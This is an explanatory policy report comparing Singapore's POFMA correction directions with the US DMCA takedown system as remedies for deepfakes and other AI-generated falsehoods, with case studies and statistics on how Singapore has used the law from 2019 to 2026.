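# Mandated corrections and removals as remedies for AI-generated falsehoods

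## How correction orders and takedown systems work

Governments have two main legal remedies for limiting the damage from false statements online. Some laws require the publisher of a false statement, or the platform that carries it, to attach an official correction and leave the statement up. Others require the platform to take the statement down after a complaint or an order. Both remedies are older than generative AI. The US Congress wrote the best-known takedown system into copyright law in 1998, and Singapore's parliament passed the best-known correction law in 2019. In *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, a worldwide survey from the National University of Singapore, Abbas, Chesterman and Putra (2026) counted 11 new laws and policies on false or harmful online information in 2016 and 71 in 2025. They also found that early laws mostly banned "false information" in general, while recent ones more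 often name a specific harm, such as deepfakes or election interference.

### Terms, and who decides

A falsehood is an untrue statement of fact, such as "the minister resigned on Tuesday" if the minister did not resign. Opinions ("the minister ought to resign"), predictions ("the minister will resign by June") and satire, such as a comedy sketch of the resignation, do not count, even if they are unfair. Some statutes define falsehood more broadly. In Singapore a statement is false in law if it is "false or misleading, whether wholly or in part", which can include an accurate figure in a misleading context.

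An AI-generated falsehood is a false statement of fact in text, image, audio or video that an AI system produced or altered. The most familiar kind is the deepfake, a realistic image, recording or video, made or altered by AI, of a person doing or saying something they did not do or say.

A correction order is any legally binding demand to publish a correction beside or about a statement that stays available. Removal means making content unavailable, by deleting it or blocking it in one country. Notice-and-takedown is one route to removal, in which a platform risks liability or a penalty if it doesn't remove content after someone notifies it.

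Systems differ in who decides that a statement is false, which is a separate question from what happens to the statement afterwards. Under notice-and-takedown, a private complainant makes an allegation and the platform acts on it, often without anybody ruling on whether the allegation is right. An official order comes from a minister, regulator, police force or election body that has judged the statement itself. Courts decide on evidence, usually after hearing both sides, and tend to take longer. Abbas and colleagues found that some countries give the question to an existing agency, some create a new body, and others leave it to judges, as Brazil did when it gave its Electoral Court power over false electoral information. Platforms also keep private appeal bodies that apply the company's own rules. Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta ordered to remove deepfakes and improve AI security* that Meta's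 Oversight Board ruled in September 2026 that the company must remove two deepfake videos from Facebook, one of them of a British Labour politician.

Either remedy can be combined with any decider. Singapore's courts can order both corrections and an end to publication under a 2014 harassment law, according to *Deepfakes in Singapore* (2026), a guide by the law firm Withers. Singapore's falsehoods law and the American copyright system differ in both remedy and decider, so if one turns out to be easier to abuse, either difference could be the cause.

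### Singapore's law, from minister to blocked website

The Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA) came into force on 2 October 2019. Any minister may use it if someone has communicated a false statement of fact in Singapore and the minister believes that acting would be in the public interest.

Both conditions are broad. Singapore Statutes Online's *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019* (2019) defines a statement as a word, number, image, sound or any mixture of these, so a deepfake video qualifies without a special clause about AI. A statement of fact is one that a reasonable person would take as a representation of fact. It counts as communicated if even one internet user in Singapore has access to it. The public interest covers security, public health, public finances, foreign relations, elections and hostility between groups. It also covers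 preventing a loss of public confidence in the government or a state body, so a minister may judge a claim about the minister's own department.

The minister instructs the POFMA Office, the agency that administers the Act, and the office must carry out the instruction. It usually issues a Correction Direction, which orders the person who communicated the statement to correct it. The *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019* (2019), in LawPlayer's unofficial copy of the full text, allows the order to require a notice that the statement is false, the government's version of the facts or a link to it, or both. The recipient may have to place the notice beside every copy they have put out, including "substantially similar" versions, and may also have to print it in a newspaper. A minister can order a correction even if the recipient honestly believed the statement or it is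 no longer online.

The *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Regulations 2019* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2019) require the direction to identify where the statement appears, give the basis on which the minister considers it false, and tell the recipient how to apply for cancellation. The direction must also state that the minister considers it in the public interest to issue it, but need not give reasons for that opinion.

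In an ordinary case from 2023, Kenneth Jeyaretnam published an article on 22 October on a website, The Ricebowl Singapore, and on four social networks. On 2 November, Singapore's finance minister had the POFMA Office issue a Correction Direction. Jeyaretnam had to publish the correction notice in all five places, according to the Ministry of Finance's *Issuance of Correction Direction under the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019* (2023).

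An individual who ignores a direction without reasonable excuse faces a fine of up to S$20,000, up to a year in prison, or both, and an organisation faces a fine of up to S$500,000. The POFMA Office's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that if people comply, their post stays up and the direction brings no criminal sanction. Spreading a harmful falsehood while knowing, or having reason to believe, that it is false remains a separate offence, with up to five years in prison for an individual.

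The minister can issue a Targeted Correction Direction to a platform without waiting for the author to refuse to comply. This direction makes the platform show the notice to everyone in Singapore who opens the material. It depends on the same two findings as a direction to the author and can be issued at the same time. On 27 May 2020, for example, the National Times Singapore page on Facebook and Facebook itself both received directions over a post about POFMA, according to the Singapore Ministry of Law's *Issuance of Directions under the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act* (2020).

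A direction to a platform that the government has listed by regulation may also require it to show the notice beside identical copies of the material and send it to users it knows have already seen it. The list includes Facebook, Instagram, X, TikTok, YouTube, LinkedIn and WeChat, but not WhatsApp. The notice must be conspicuous and readable where the user is, so a bare link to a correction elsewhere is not enough. In serious cases the minister can issue a General Correction Direction, which requires platforms, newspapers, broadcasters or phone companies to carry the correction to their whole audience in Singapore.

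POFMA also contains removal powers. A Stop Communication Direction makes the author withdraw the statement in Singapore, and a Disabling Direction makes the platform block it there. In its summary of the law, *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act*, the POFMA Office calls corrections its "primary tools" and keeps removal for more serious cases. Its *POFMA Action Taken Up To 1 Jul 2026* (2026) lists 146 Correction Directions and no use of either removal power. This restraint is a policy, however. The legal conditions for blocking a post are word for word the same as those for correcting it, so a less restrained minister could start with removal.

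If the author or platform does not comply with an order and the statement is still online, the minister can direct Singapore's media regulator to order internet providers to block the page or site. A provider that does not block it faces fines of up to S$20,000 a day, capped at S$500,000 in total.

A further measure restricts the income of repeat offenders. If at least three different statements under active directions first appeared on a website or page within the previous six months, a minister may name it a declared online location for up to two years. The declaration can require the site to display a notice of its status to every visitor. The site may keep publishing, but its operator commits an offence by taking advertising revenue or subscriptions, and after ten working days advertising firms must take reasonable steps to keep paid content off it. If paid content still appears, or the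 operator leaves the notice off, the minister can have the site blocked.

### Challenging a direction

A recipient who objects must first apply to the minister who gave the instruction. If the minister does not answer within two working days, the application counts as refused. After a refusal, the recipient has 14 days to go to the High Court. According to Singapore Courts, the judiciary's website, filing costs S$200, there is no hearing fee for the first three days, and the hearing takes place on the sixth working day after the court accepts the papers. When the procedure came out, Asia News Network's *Singapore's fake news law to come into effect Oct 2* (2019) reported that a challenge could take as little as nine days. Under Singapore Statutes Online's *Supreme Court of Judicature (Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation) Rules 2019* (2019), an individual who loses does not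 normally pay the government's costs, and a further appeal to the Court of Appeal needs a judge's permission.

Challenging a direction is cheap and quick for a court case. But the direction stays in force during the challenge unless compliance appears technically impossible, and the court can set it aside only on a few listed grounds, which the recipient must prove. The Court of Appeal saw little harm in this arrangement in 2021 because, according to Singapore Courts' *Deconstructing the legal contours of POFMA*, the recipient of a Correction Direction can keep the statement up and tell readers that a challenge is under way.

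The review rate, the share of orders or removals that someone challenges before a court or an independent body, is a better test of the system than the fee for bringing a challenge. The number of challenges is meaningful only alongside the total number of orders or removals, since three appeals against five orders would indicate a very different system from three against five thousand.

### The American copyright takedown

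Section 512 of the US copyright statute came from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, or DMCA. It deals with copyright infringement rather than falsehood, but most later takedown laws can be understood only by comparison with it. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* describes the law as based on a "grand bargain" between the content industries and internet companies. Platforms receive immunity from damages, known as a safe harbor, but must act when a copyright owner complains. They need not search for infringing uploads.

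The copyright owner first sends a notice to the platform's registered agent, identifying the work and the upload and giving the upload's location. The sender must state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised, but only the claim to be the owner or the owner's representative is made under penalty of perjury. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents that material is infringing is liable for the damage, though it is hard to prove what a sender knew.

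To keep the safe harbor, the platform must then "expeditiously" remove the upload or disable access to it. Congress did not set a deadline in hours, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* explains that the proper speed depends on the platform's type and size. It also notes that compliance is voluntary, so a platform may ignore a notice and defend any lawsuit without the safe harbor.

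Next the platform tells the uploader, who can accept the takedown or formally object by sending a counter-notice. The counter-notice must state, under penalty of perjury, a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake. It must also include the uploader's name, address and telephone number and consent to the jurisdiction of a federal court. The platform forwards the counter-notice to the complainant. Under section 512 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, the platform must restore the material between 10 and 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice, unless it first learns that the complainant has sued.

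A judge sees the dispute only if the uploader objects and the complainant then goes to court. Otherwise nobody decides whether the complaint was correct, and if the uploader never objects, the material stays down.

### Why the platform leans towards removal

Lawyers use the term over-removal for platforms taking down lawful content because removing it is cheaper or safer than keeping it. A platform that keeps an upload after a notice may owe damages. If it removes a lawful upload in good faith, section 512 protects it from claims by the uploader, provided it passes on the notice and honours any counter-notice. The platform itself loses almost nothing when it removes a post. Suppose, with invented figures, that a post earns a platform ten cents and that leaving up an unlawful one costs it $10,000. Removal is then cheaper whenever the chance that the complaint is sound exceeds one in 100,000,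 even before counting the cost of investigating.

Uploaders face pressure in the same direction. To object to a takedown, they must give a stranger their home address and risk a lawsuit, and platforms must have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts. Some people will stop posting such material. This is a chilling effect, in which people withhold or soften lawful speech because they fear a legal or official response. Correction orders can also cause it, since a speaker may prefer silence to carrying an official notice of error.

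The copyright version of the incentive weakened on 25 March 2026, when the US Supreme Court decided *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the court held that contributory liability for a user's infringement requires intent, which a copyright owner can show only if the company induced the infringement or tailored its service to it. Knowing about an infringing upload and doing nothing is no longer enough. The law firm Goodwin, in *Supreme Court Scales Back Copyright Contributory Liability for Online Services* (2026), reads the decision as covering social media as well as internet providers, and quotes Justice Sotomayor's view that it "consigns" the safe harbor "to obsolescence". Another firm, Perkins Coie, in *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory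 Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* (2026), expects most companies to keep following the takedown rules as extra protection. That seems the likelier outcome for a while, since the takedown systems already exist and cost little to run.

The asymmetry also arises outside copyright, wherever a law penalises a platform for keeping content and protects it for removing content. Abbas and colleagues note that the US Take It Down Act of 2025, which concerns intimate images posted without consent, also has good-faith liability protections. A Targeted Correction Direction gives the platform different incentives. A platform that disobeys can be fined up to S$1 million, but it can comply by adding a notice, and it gains no legal advantage by deleting the post as well.

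### Three kinds of AI-generated falsehood that strain both remedies

A deepfake of an identifiable person is the simplest case because the factual question is only whether the person did or said this, and that person is well placed to answer it. But a correction leaves the vivid face and voice playing beside a line of text. Removal takes down the recording, but viewers then cannot judge a disputed one for themselves. Copyright takedowns fit badly because, as the Copyright Office warns, someone who merely appears in an image usually does not own it and so cannot send a notice. Some governments have therefore written separate rules. In Singapore, according to Withers, it is an offence to publish a realistic fake of a candidate between the issue of the election writ and the close of polling.

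Other falsehoods spread through hundreds of near-identical posts from disposable accounts, each with slightly different wording or pictures. Generative AI makes these variations very easy to produce. A Correction Direction needs an author, and officials can serve an untraceable one through a notice in the government gazette, but someone using a throwaway account has nothing to lose by ignoring it. The author's duty extends only to their own similar statements, and the platform's duty covers only identical copies by other people, so a paraphrase from a new account escapes both. Takedown works no better because each notice must identify particular material. The Copyright Office lists new instances of the same work among the main reasons removed material seems to come back. POFMA's Account Restriction Direction is meant for this problem and requires a platform to shut out accounts that a minister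 finds to be fake or controlled by a bot, but the POFMA Office had issued none by July 2026.

If a chatbot falsely tells a user that a local politician has a fraud conviction, there may be no public post to correct and no web address to put in a notice, and the next user may get different words. It is also unclear who the speaker is. Under POFMA, those who only provide an intermediary service are exempt from Correction Directions. The Act describes such a service as giving access to material from third parties, and an answer generated by the company's own model does not easily fit that description. In May 2026, a Munich court held that Google could be directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The ruling is preliminary and Google is appealing it.

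### One deepfake, 48 hours

A hypothetical case illustrates the difference. An anonymous Facebook account posts a 40-second clip at 8 a.m. on a Monday, in a month with no public holidays. The clip shows Singapore's finance minister announcing a freeze on bank withdrawals from Wednesday. Somebody made it by using AI to alter a broadcaster's footage of a real press conference.

If the minister acts quickly, he or she sends correction directions to the account and to Facebook by 2 p.m. The account's owner does nothing. By the evening, Facebook shows a notice to everyone in Singapore who opens the clip, and it may have to send the notice to those who watched it earlier. The clip still plays, and viewers in Malaysia see no notice. A cropped copy on Facebook needs a new direction, and X needs a separate one. The clip is also spreading on WhatsApp, where the power over identical copies does not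 apply. The minister could take much longer, since the Act sets no deadline for issuing a direction. The two real directions described above came 11 and 12 days after the posts, though neither concerned a bank run.

To use a copyright notice, the minister has to get the broadcaster to complain, because the broadcaster owns the footage. Suppose the broadcaster sends its notice at 10 a.m. and Facebook removes the clip by the evening. Nobody has considered whether the announcement was real, and the altered copies stay up until the broadcaster finds them. On Tuesday the broadcaster sends a second notice, which also takes down a fact-checker's post that replays the clip to debunk it. The fact-checker has a good argument that the post is fair use and files a counter-notice that day, but can expect the post back no earlier than the Tuesday two weeks later, when it is too late to be useful.

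A Disabling Direction would achieve the same result as action by the platform, but on the minister's order. Facebook users in Singapore would lose access to the clip by Monday evening, while users elsewhere could still watch it. The minister could also apply in person to the Protection from Harassment Court, which sometimes issues orders within 48 hours, according to Withers. This is the only one of these routes that could put the evidence before a judge by Wednesday morning.

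Now suppose the clip is genuine and the government would rather people had not seen it. The account's owner applies for cancellation at 6 p.m. on Monday. Applications after 4 p.m. count as the next day's, so the minister has until Thursday to reply. If the minister refuses that day and the owner files in court on Friday, the hearing falls on the second Monday after the post, whether the government issued a correction order or a Disabling Direction. During those two weeks, a correction order lets the public watch the recording with an official denial attached, while a Disabling Direction prevents anyone in Singapore from opening it on Facebook.

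## Singapore's record of correction directions, 2019 to 2026

The POFMA Office, which publishes a running count of ministers' orders under the Act, had listed 92 cases by 1 July 2026. These led to 146 Correction Directions to authors and publishers, 39 Targeted Correction Directions to platforms and five General Correction Directions. Ministers had also ordered internet providers to block websites five times and platforms to cut off pages three times. They had named 27 declared online locations, which are sites and pages whose operators may not profit from them. They had not used a Stop Communication Direction or a Disabling Direction.

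One case can produce several directions, because each publisher of a claim receives its own. For example, the Ministry of Law's *Issuance of Correction Directions* (2025) announced one direction to The Online Citizen, an independent news site that often criticises the government, and another to Twenty Two Thirty, which had posted a video on YouTube. Both concerned claims about the same house, 26 Ridout Road.

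The 92 cases in six and three-quarter years average about one every four weeks, but they came in clusters. The POFMA Office's *Media Centre* lists no new correction between 17 November 2025 and 17 March 2026, and then three within ten days. Ministers then stopped again, and the totals for cases and directions in the Office's *POFMA Action Taken Up To 31 Mar 2026* (2026) had not changed by 1 July.

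Most uses of the law have had nothing to do with an emergency. COVID-19 was the subject of 21 of the 38 cases between 2020 and March 2023. The other 54 cases on record date from the law's first three months or from after March 2023.

The official count does not sort the orders by topic or recipient. Goh (2024) did this for The Straits Times, Singapore's main English-language newspaper, in *Govt to continue studying if levers beyond Pofma are needed*, using a dataset of the 163 orders the newspaper had found up to June 2024.

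| Type of order | Goh, June 2024 | POFMA Office, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correction Direction (author or publisher) | 113 | 146 |
| Targeted Correction Direction (platform) | 20 | 39 |
| General Correction Direction (whole audience) | 5 | 5 |
| Access blocking order (internet providers) | 3 | 5 |
| Access disabling order (platform, for a declared location) | 4 | 3 |
| Declared online locations | 16 | 27 |

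The newspaper's categories add up to 161 rather than 163, and it counted one more disabling order than the government did two years later, so small differences between the columns mean little. These discrepancies are too small to explain the growth in targeted directions, which nearly doubled while ordinary Correction Directions rose by 29%. Targeted directions grew partly because more recipients have refused to post the notice, which leads the minister to turn to the platforms.

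### What happens when a publisher refuses

Some corrected statements have been taken down without a removal order. Leong Mun Wai, an opposition politician, deleted his post after a direction and in February 2024 stepped down as his party's secretary-general to "take responsibility" for it, as Goh reported. In September 2023 a minister issued a direction to the East Asia Forum, an Australia-based site, over an article by a Singapore academic, and the government blocked the site. The academic apologised and asked for the article to be taken down everywhere, and it was gone by the time the minister cancelled the direction. The Ministry of Communications and Information's *MCI directs IMDA to remove access blocking orders to East Asia Forum* (2023) announced the end of the block nine days after the direction. This is the only cancelled Correction Direction mentioned in the official count.

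Singapore can block a website that refuses to comply with a correction direction. On 9 November 2025 MalaysiaNow, a Malaysian news site, published an article about Singapore's treatment of Pannir Selvam Pranthaman, a prisoner its courts had sentenced to death. The government issued the correction direction on 15 November. MalaysiaNow publicly rejected it, and two days later the government ordered internet providers to block the site, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *MDDI Directs IMDA To Block Access To MalaysiaNow* (2025). The same sequence had happened to the East Asia Forum in January 2025 over a second article. The ministry's *MDDI Directs IMDA to Block Access to East Asia Forum* (2025) mentions three reminders in the two days between the direction and the block, and a promise to lift the block if the site complied in full.

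The government defends the blocks by saying that it asked only for the facts to appear beside the article, so that readers could compare the two, and that the publisher can end the block at any time. This describes the demand fairly. But each of these orders blocked an entire site, whereas a Disabling Direction hides only the false material, so the zeros in the official count are a poor guide to how much Singapore's readers have lost.

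Refusing to post a correction on social media has had milder consequences. Sammy Obeid, a comedian, wrote on 27 August 2025 that Singapore's media regulator had made him cut all references to Gaza from his script and had then rejected it. He ignored the correction direction issued on 1 September. Three days later the minister required Meta and X to attach the notice themselves, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Minister for Digital Development and Information Instructs POFMA Office* (2025). Ministers had also sent targeted directions to Meta, LinkedIn and X over each of the two blocked news sites. Meta can put a notice on a Facebook post without the author's help, but only the owner can put one on an independent website, so blocking is the government's remaining way to enforce the order.

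The government can order a platform to block a whole page when its operator breaks the conditions of a declaration. In February 2020 it named the States Times Review page on Facebook a declared online location. The operator had ignored every direction up to then and did not display the required warning, according to the Ministry of Communications and Information's *Minister For Communications And Information Directs POFMA Office To Issue Disabling Order*. The government then ordered Facebook to block the page for users in Singapore. Facebook complied but called the order disproportionate. Goh found that platforms complied with every order in the law's first five years.

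Prosecution for refusing a correction is recent. In April 2026 the POFMA Office (2026) announced a charge against the activist Kokila Annamalai for allegedly defying a direction about prisoners awaiting execution. She had published an article explaining why she would not comply, and she contested the charge in October. It is the first such trial, according to CNA's *Activist Kokila Annamalai contests charge of allegedly defying POFMA order* (2026).

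Singapore also blocks websites without using POFMA. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Six inauthentic websites blocked* (2026) announced on 23 April 2026 that the media regulator was blocking six foreign-run sites that posed as Singaporean ones. The government said the sites could be used for hostile information campaigns, which is a judgment about possible future use rather than about a specific false statement. POFMA's tally of blocking orders stood at five both before and after that date, so the POFMA tables alone omit these six blocks and make Singapore look more restrained than it is.

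### Topics, ministries and recipients

COVID-19 was the largest topic in The Straits Times's dataset, with 44 of the 163 orders. The next largest were the 2023 Ridout Road affair, about two ministers' rental of state-owned houses, with 11 orders, and claims that the government planned for a population of 10 million, with 10. The years with the most orders were 2020, with 65, and 2023, with 43.

The Ministry of Communications and Information issued the most orders, 24, mainly because its minister handles blocking and declarations for the whole government. The Ministry of Health issued 23 and the Ministry of Home Affairs 22. Among individual ministers, K Shanmugam, who was minister for both law and home affairs for most of the period, issued 28. Facebook was the most common location, involved in 110 orders, compared with 44 for independent websites and nine for TikTok.

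Carol Soon, a researcher at Singapore's Institute of Policy Studies, told the newspaper that most directions rested on two of the Act's public-interest grounds, one that includes public health and one about confidence in the government. She thought the public supported the pandemic corrections, but that the corrections about confidence showed how little the government tolerates claims that could damage trust in its integrity.

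Three recipients account for 60 of the 163 orders, or 37%. Alex Tan, who ran States Times Review and several other Facebook pages, received 27. The Online Citizen received 21, including those to Gutzy Asia, the site its staff moved to after the first declaration against it. Kenneth Jeyaretnam, the leader of the small opposition Reform Party, received 12. Tan ignored the directions to his States Times Review page, while Jeyaretnam complied with all of his and kept posting.

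Singapore's authorities gave 20 Correction Directions between the issue of the writ and polling day in the 2020 general election. Ministers were seeking re-election, so their permanent secretaries, the most senior civil servants in each ministry, made the decisions. This keeps candidates from ruling directly on their opponents' statements, but it is a weak safeguard because the officials had worked for those ministers until the campaign started and could expect to do so again if the government won.

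Some disputes are settled privately and never appear in the register. In October 2021, the home affairs ministry wrote privately to eight people and one Facebook page that had misrepresented what Shanmugam had told parliament. Eight of the nine apologised or corrected their posts, and only the activist Jolovan Wham received a Correction Direction. The government has therefore pressed more people to make corrections than the number of directions suggests, but nobody outside the government knows how many more.

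### How long a correction takes

Orders in the dataset came an average of 6.25 days after the post, and the most common gap was one day. Many corrections were quick, but some very slow ones raised the average. Excluding a few outliers, the longest gap was 40 days, for a blog post about COVID-19 vaccines from 20 October 2021 that the government corrected on 29 November.

The fast cases were mostly rumours that a ministry could check against its own records, such as a claim that COVID-19 had closed a railway station. Recent corrections have been slower. At least six of the seven that ministers announced between September 2025 and March 2026 came five to 21 days after the first post. They concerned matters such as the licensing of Obeid's show and, according to Mothership's *S'pore TikToker issued POFMA order for comments on Chinese community leadership programme* (2025), an alleged plan to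 attract mainland Chinese and groom them as leaders.

Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told The Straits Times that the average delay seemed at odds with the promise of speedy responses, especially now that AI helps falsehoods spread and change form. A correction after six days is of little use against a fake video that does its damage in an afternoon. The one-day corrections show that ministers can act faster when they want to, so the usual delay probably comes from checking facts and deciding whether to act. The published tally has no category for AI-generated content. When the newspaper asked in 2024 whether the law could deal with such content, two ministries said it could "under some conditions", which they did not specify.

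### A COVID-19 correction on the day of the post

On 18 April 2020, a post on Alex Tan's Facebook page Singapore States Times gave the previous day's COVID-19 figures as 1,146 new cases and 5,573 in total. According to the post, the health minister, Gan Kim Yong, had ordered the number halved to limit panic, by having it published in the afternoon rather than late at night. The post also accused the government of earlier cover-ups and credited States Times Review with exposing them.

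The minister for health acted the same day. The POFMA Office (2020) issued a Correction Direction to the page and, without waiting to see whether it would comply, a Targeted Correction Direction to Facebook. States Times Review had ignored all its directions two months earlier, so waiting would probably have achieved nothing.

The government replied on Gov.sg (2020) that there had been 623 new cases by noon on 17 April, and 5,050 in total. It said the health ministry had used noon as its daily cut-off since the start of the outbreak, and had recently begun to release a preliminary total each afternoon and the details at night. It also said nobody had told the ministry to under-report. Both sets of figures imply the same total for the day before, 4,427, so the dispute over numbers was only about the count for 17 April.

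This is close to the best case for a correction order. The central claim was a number, the ministry had the records, and the rebuttal explained the calculation behind its own figure. Readers of the post could see both versions within a day. The allegation that the minister ordered the count halved is harder to settle this way, because the only evidence against it was the accused government's own denial.

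Quickly correcting the page did not change what its operator published, and further directions followed, including one on 5 May about cases in schools. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Facebook pages declared as Declared Online Locations under POFMA* records that the government then named two of Tan's Facebook pages as declared online locations, citing the April direction among its grounds.

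### The Online Citizen and the minister's answers

The second case began on 11 February 2026, when Declassified UK, a British investigative outlet, published Israeli military data on soldiers with more than one nationality who had served during the Gaza conflict. Two of them held Singapore passports. The report did not name them. Three members of parliament asked the government about it, and Shanmugam, by then coordinating minister for national security as well as home affairs minister, answered on 5 March. He told them that his ministry had no "substantiated information" that any Singaporean had served, and that it had asked Israel for information but had not received a reply.

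The same day, The Online Citizen published a commentary on his answers, *The art of saying everything while confirming nothing* (2026). It argued that a formal request to Israel suggested that Singapore had something definite to ask about. It also found it hard to believe that the domestic security service, which had pieced together a former teacher's plans to join Hamas over eleven years, could not trace two soldiers. It noted that Shanmugam, a frequent user of POFMA, had not used it against Declassified UK.

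Three weeks later, on 26 March, Shanmugam had the POFMA Office issue a Correction Direction to the site's chief editor, Terry Xu, and its Taiwanese publisher, Miao Yi Infotech. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of correction direction under the POFMA 2019 for falsehoods* (2026) identified six false statements, paraphrased here beside the nearest wording in the article.

| Statement that the ministry called false | Nearest wording in the article |
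|---|---|
| The minister deliberately gave incomplete answers | The answers were "notably incomplete"; unable to deny or act easily, "he has chosen" to do neither |
| The government had information to act on, including the soldiers' identities | The request "implies Singapore had something specific enough to act on diplomatically" |
| It could identify the two but chose not to | That the security service cannot identify them is "a significant ask of the reader's credulity" |
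| It spared them detention under the Internal Security Act to protect relations with Israel | Using that Act would mean "an extraordinary diplomatic rupture with Israel" |
| It took no POFMA action against Declassified UK because the report was true | If a search had found nothing, "the most natural response would have been categorical denial" |
| It chose not to use a Penal Code offence because of its ties with Israel | Using the offence "would require legal contortions" |

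The ministry gave the same rebuttal to most of these. It said the government knew nothing about the two soldiers beyond the Declassified UK report, which contained no identifying details. The government had therefore asked Israel about them, and could not take action against anyone or judge whether the report was false. The ministry said the minister had answered using all the information he had.

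The Online Citizen put up the notices but rejected them. In *Analytical Inference Is not a false statement of fact* (2026), it argued that the direction had rewritten inferences from public conduct as claims of inside knowledge and then declared those claims false. It quoted Shanmugam's 2019 assurance to parliament that views based on accurate facts fell outside the law. It also found it contradictory that the government could not tell whether the Declassified UK report was true but could tell that inferences drawn from it were false.

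The charge of contradiction is the weaker part of this reply, because a government can know what is in its own files, and why it did not act, without knowing whether two soldiers exist. The complaint about rewriting is stronger, though it applies unevenly. The article comes close to accusing the minister of deliberate evasion, and the reply leaves out the sentence saying he "has chosen" to do so. But the article leads readers towards the conclusions that the government had the soldiers' identities and that the report was true without stating either. The test under the Act is whether a reasonable person would take the words as a representation of fact, and reasonable people could disagree about whether an insinuation meets it.

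Most of the six statements concern motives and the contents of secret files, so readers cannot check the government's denial of them the way they could check whether a station had closed. The minister who ruled on the article was also the person it criticised.

The article is still online in full. The official notice comes first, followed by the publisher's rejection of it and a link to the point-by-point reply, so readers can judge the dispute for themselves.

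A more ordinary direction had come three days earlier from the law minister, Edwin Tong. The Ministry of Law's *Issuance of Correction Direction* (2026) concerned an article of 9 March on the reappointment of the attorney-general, Lucien Wong. The Online Citizen had written, among other things, that an opposition member had not been allowed to ask follow-up questions in a debate, and that the constitution sets the attorney-general's retirement age at 60 without qualification. Anyone can check those claims against the parliamentary record and the constitution. Mothership's *Terry Xu & TOC publisher issued POFMA order over Attorney-General appointment article* (2026) described Heidoh, a second site that carried the article, as an "AI-driven media platform", but the government objected to the claims themselves, not to how they were produced.

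Both directions also required a print notice in The Straits Times. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) justified this in *MDDI-MinLaw Joint Statement on Print Correction Notices under POFMA* (2026) by citing the publisher's history and the need to reach people who had heard the claims offline. The Online Citizen says it had to pay for the print publication. Gerald Giam, an opposition member of parliament, asked how the government would keep the power to require print notices from becoming a financial penalty. In *MDDI's Response to PQ on Criteria for Invoking Section 11(3)(B) of POFMA* (2026), the ministry referred him to an earlier answer, *MDDI's Response to PQ on Rationale for Correction Direction* (2026), which does not mention the cost.

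The police also began looking into the 5 March article for possible offences. On 30 June the government made Heidoh and an alternate address of The Online Citizen's website declared online locations from 1 July. In *The Online Citizen's (TOC) alternate website and Heidoh's website* (2026), the Ministry of Digital Development and Information accused the operator of using the new addresses to carry advertising that the existing declaration restricted. The government based the move on the nine statements in the two March directions. Six of them came from the article about the soldiers, twice the number that a declaration requires. A minister can apparently meet the threshold with a single direction by dividing one commentary into enough separate statements.

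### Are critics singled out?

All 11 declarations in force after 1 July 2026 apply to two publishers. Six cover sites and accounts of The Online Citizen's operator, and five cover those of the Transformative Justice Collective, which campaigns against the death penalty. Three recipients also received 37% of orders, so the law looks aimed at the government's critics. In 2024, Soon observed that false statements appear in many parts of the internet, but that the government generally acts against prominent political figures and activists. She took this as a sign that it recognises their influence.

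In December 2024 the home affairs ministry used POFMA to order The Online Citizen to correct an article that accused the state of using Correction Directions to suppress dissent on the death penalty (Malay Mail, 2024). The ministry rejected the accusation and restated the Act's two conditions for a direction, but those conditions do not show how ministers choose among the statements that meet them.

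A publisher may receive many correction directions because it makes more false statements than others do, or because ministers correct its false statements more readily than similar ones elsewhere. In an invented example, a critical site publishes 50 false statements in a year and receives ten directions, while a pro-government page publishes ten and receives two. The critical site receives five times as many directions, but both publishers receive one for every five false statements. If the pro-government page had also published 50 false statements and received only two directions, its rate would have been one in 25, and the difference would be selective enforcement.

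The official figures include the number of directions but not the number of false statements, so they cannot show which of the two explanations is correct. The Online Citizen's 25 directions by March 2026 are consistent with either.

A few cases allow a rough comparison between people who made similar claims. In the 2021 episode, the ministry wrote to all nine publishers of the same misrepresentation, and only the one who had neither apologised nor corrected his post received a direction. In February 2025, at least one publisher besides The Online Citizen was corrected over Ridout Road. Some recipients had no obvious place in politics, such as the handbag brand Aupen and Nicholas Tan, whose complaints about the state's intellectual property office led to directions in the Ministry of Law's *Issuance of Correction Directions* (2025). These cases are evidence against the idea that ministers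 pick targets purely by political loyalty, but the evidence is weak because it includes only publishers whom a ministry had already noticed.

At least six of the seven corrections announced between September 2025 and March 2026 concerned what a minister, ministry or state agency had done. Only ministers can start the process, and they have both the knowledge and the motive to correct false accusations against their own departments. They lack the same motive to correct false statements that flatter the government. Leaving the decision to ministers would therefore over-represent critics among those corrected, even if every minister acted honestly and every correction was accurate.

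A proper test would start by collecting claims about public affairs from critics, government supporters and ordinary users, and having fact-checkers rate them without knowing who made them. Researchers could then compare how often each group's false claims led to a direction, matching claims by reach and subject. They would also need the government's records of decisions not to act, including the reports that the public sends to the POFMA Office, private warning letters, and cases where a ministry looked at a claim and left it alone. The Declassified UK report is a rare case where a ministry left a claim alone and the government explained why.

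That example also shows a side effect of correcting selectively. Eugene Tan, a law professor at Singapore Management University, warned in 2024 that people might come to assume a statement is probably true if no direction follows. The Online Citizen drew nearly that inference from the minister's silence in its commentary, and the ministry corrected it for doing so.

Some of the unequal treatment is declared policy. The government gives The Online Citizen heavier measures, such as the newspaper notice, because of its record. Heavier penalties for repeat offenders are normal in most areas of law, but here each step relies on the earlier directions having been right and even-handed. If they were not, the later penalties make the unfairness worse.

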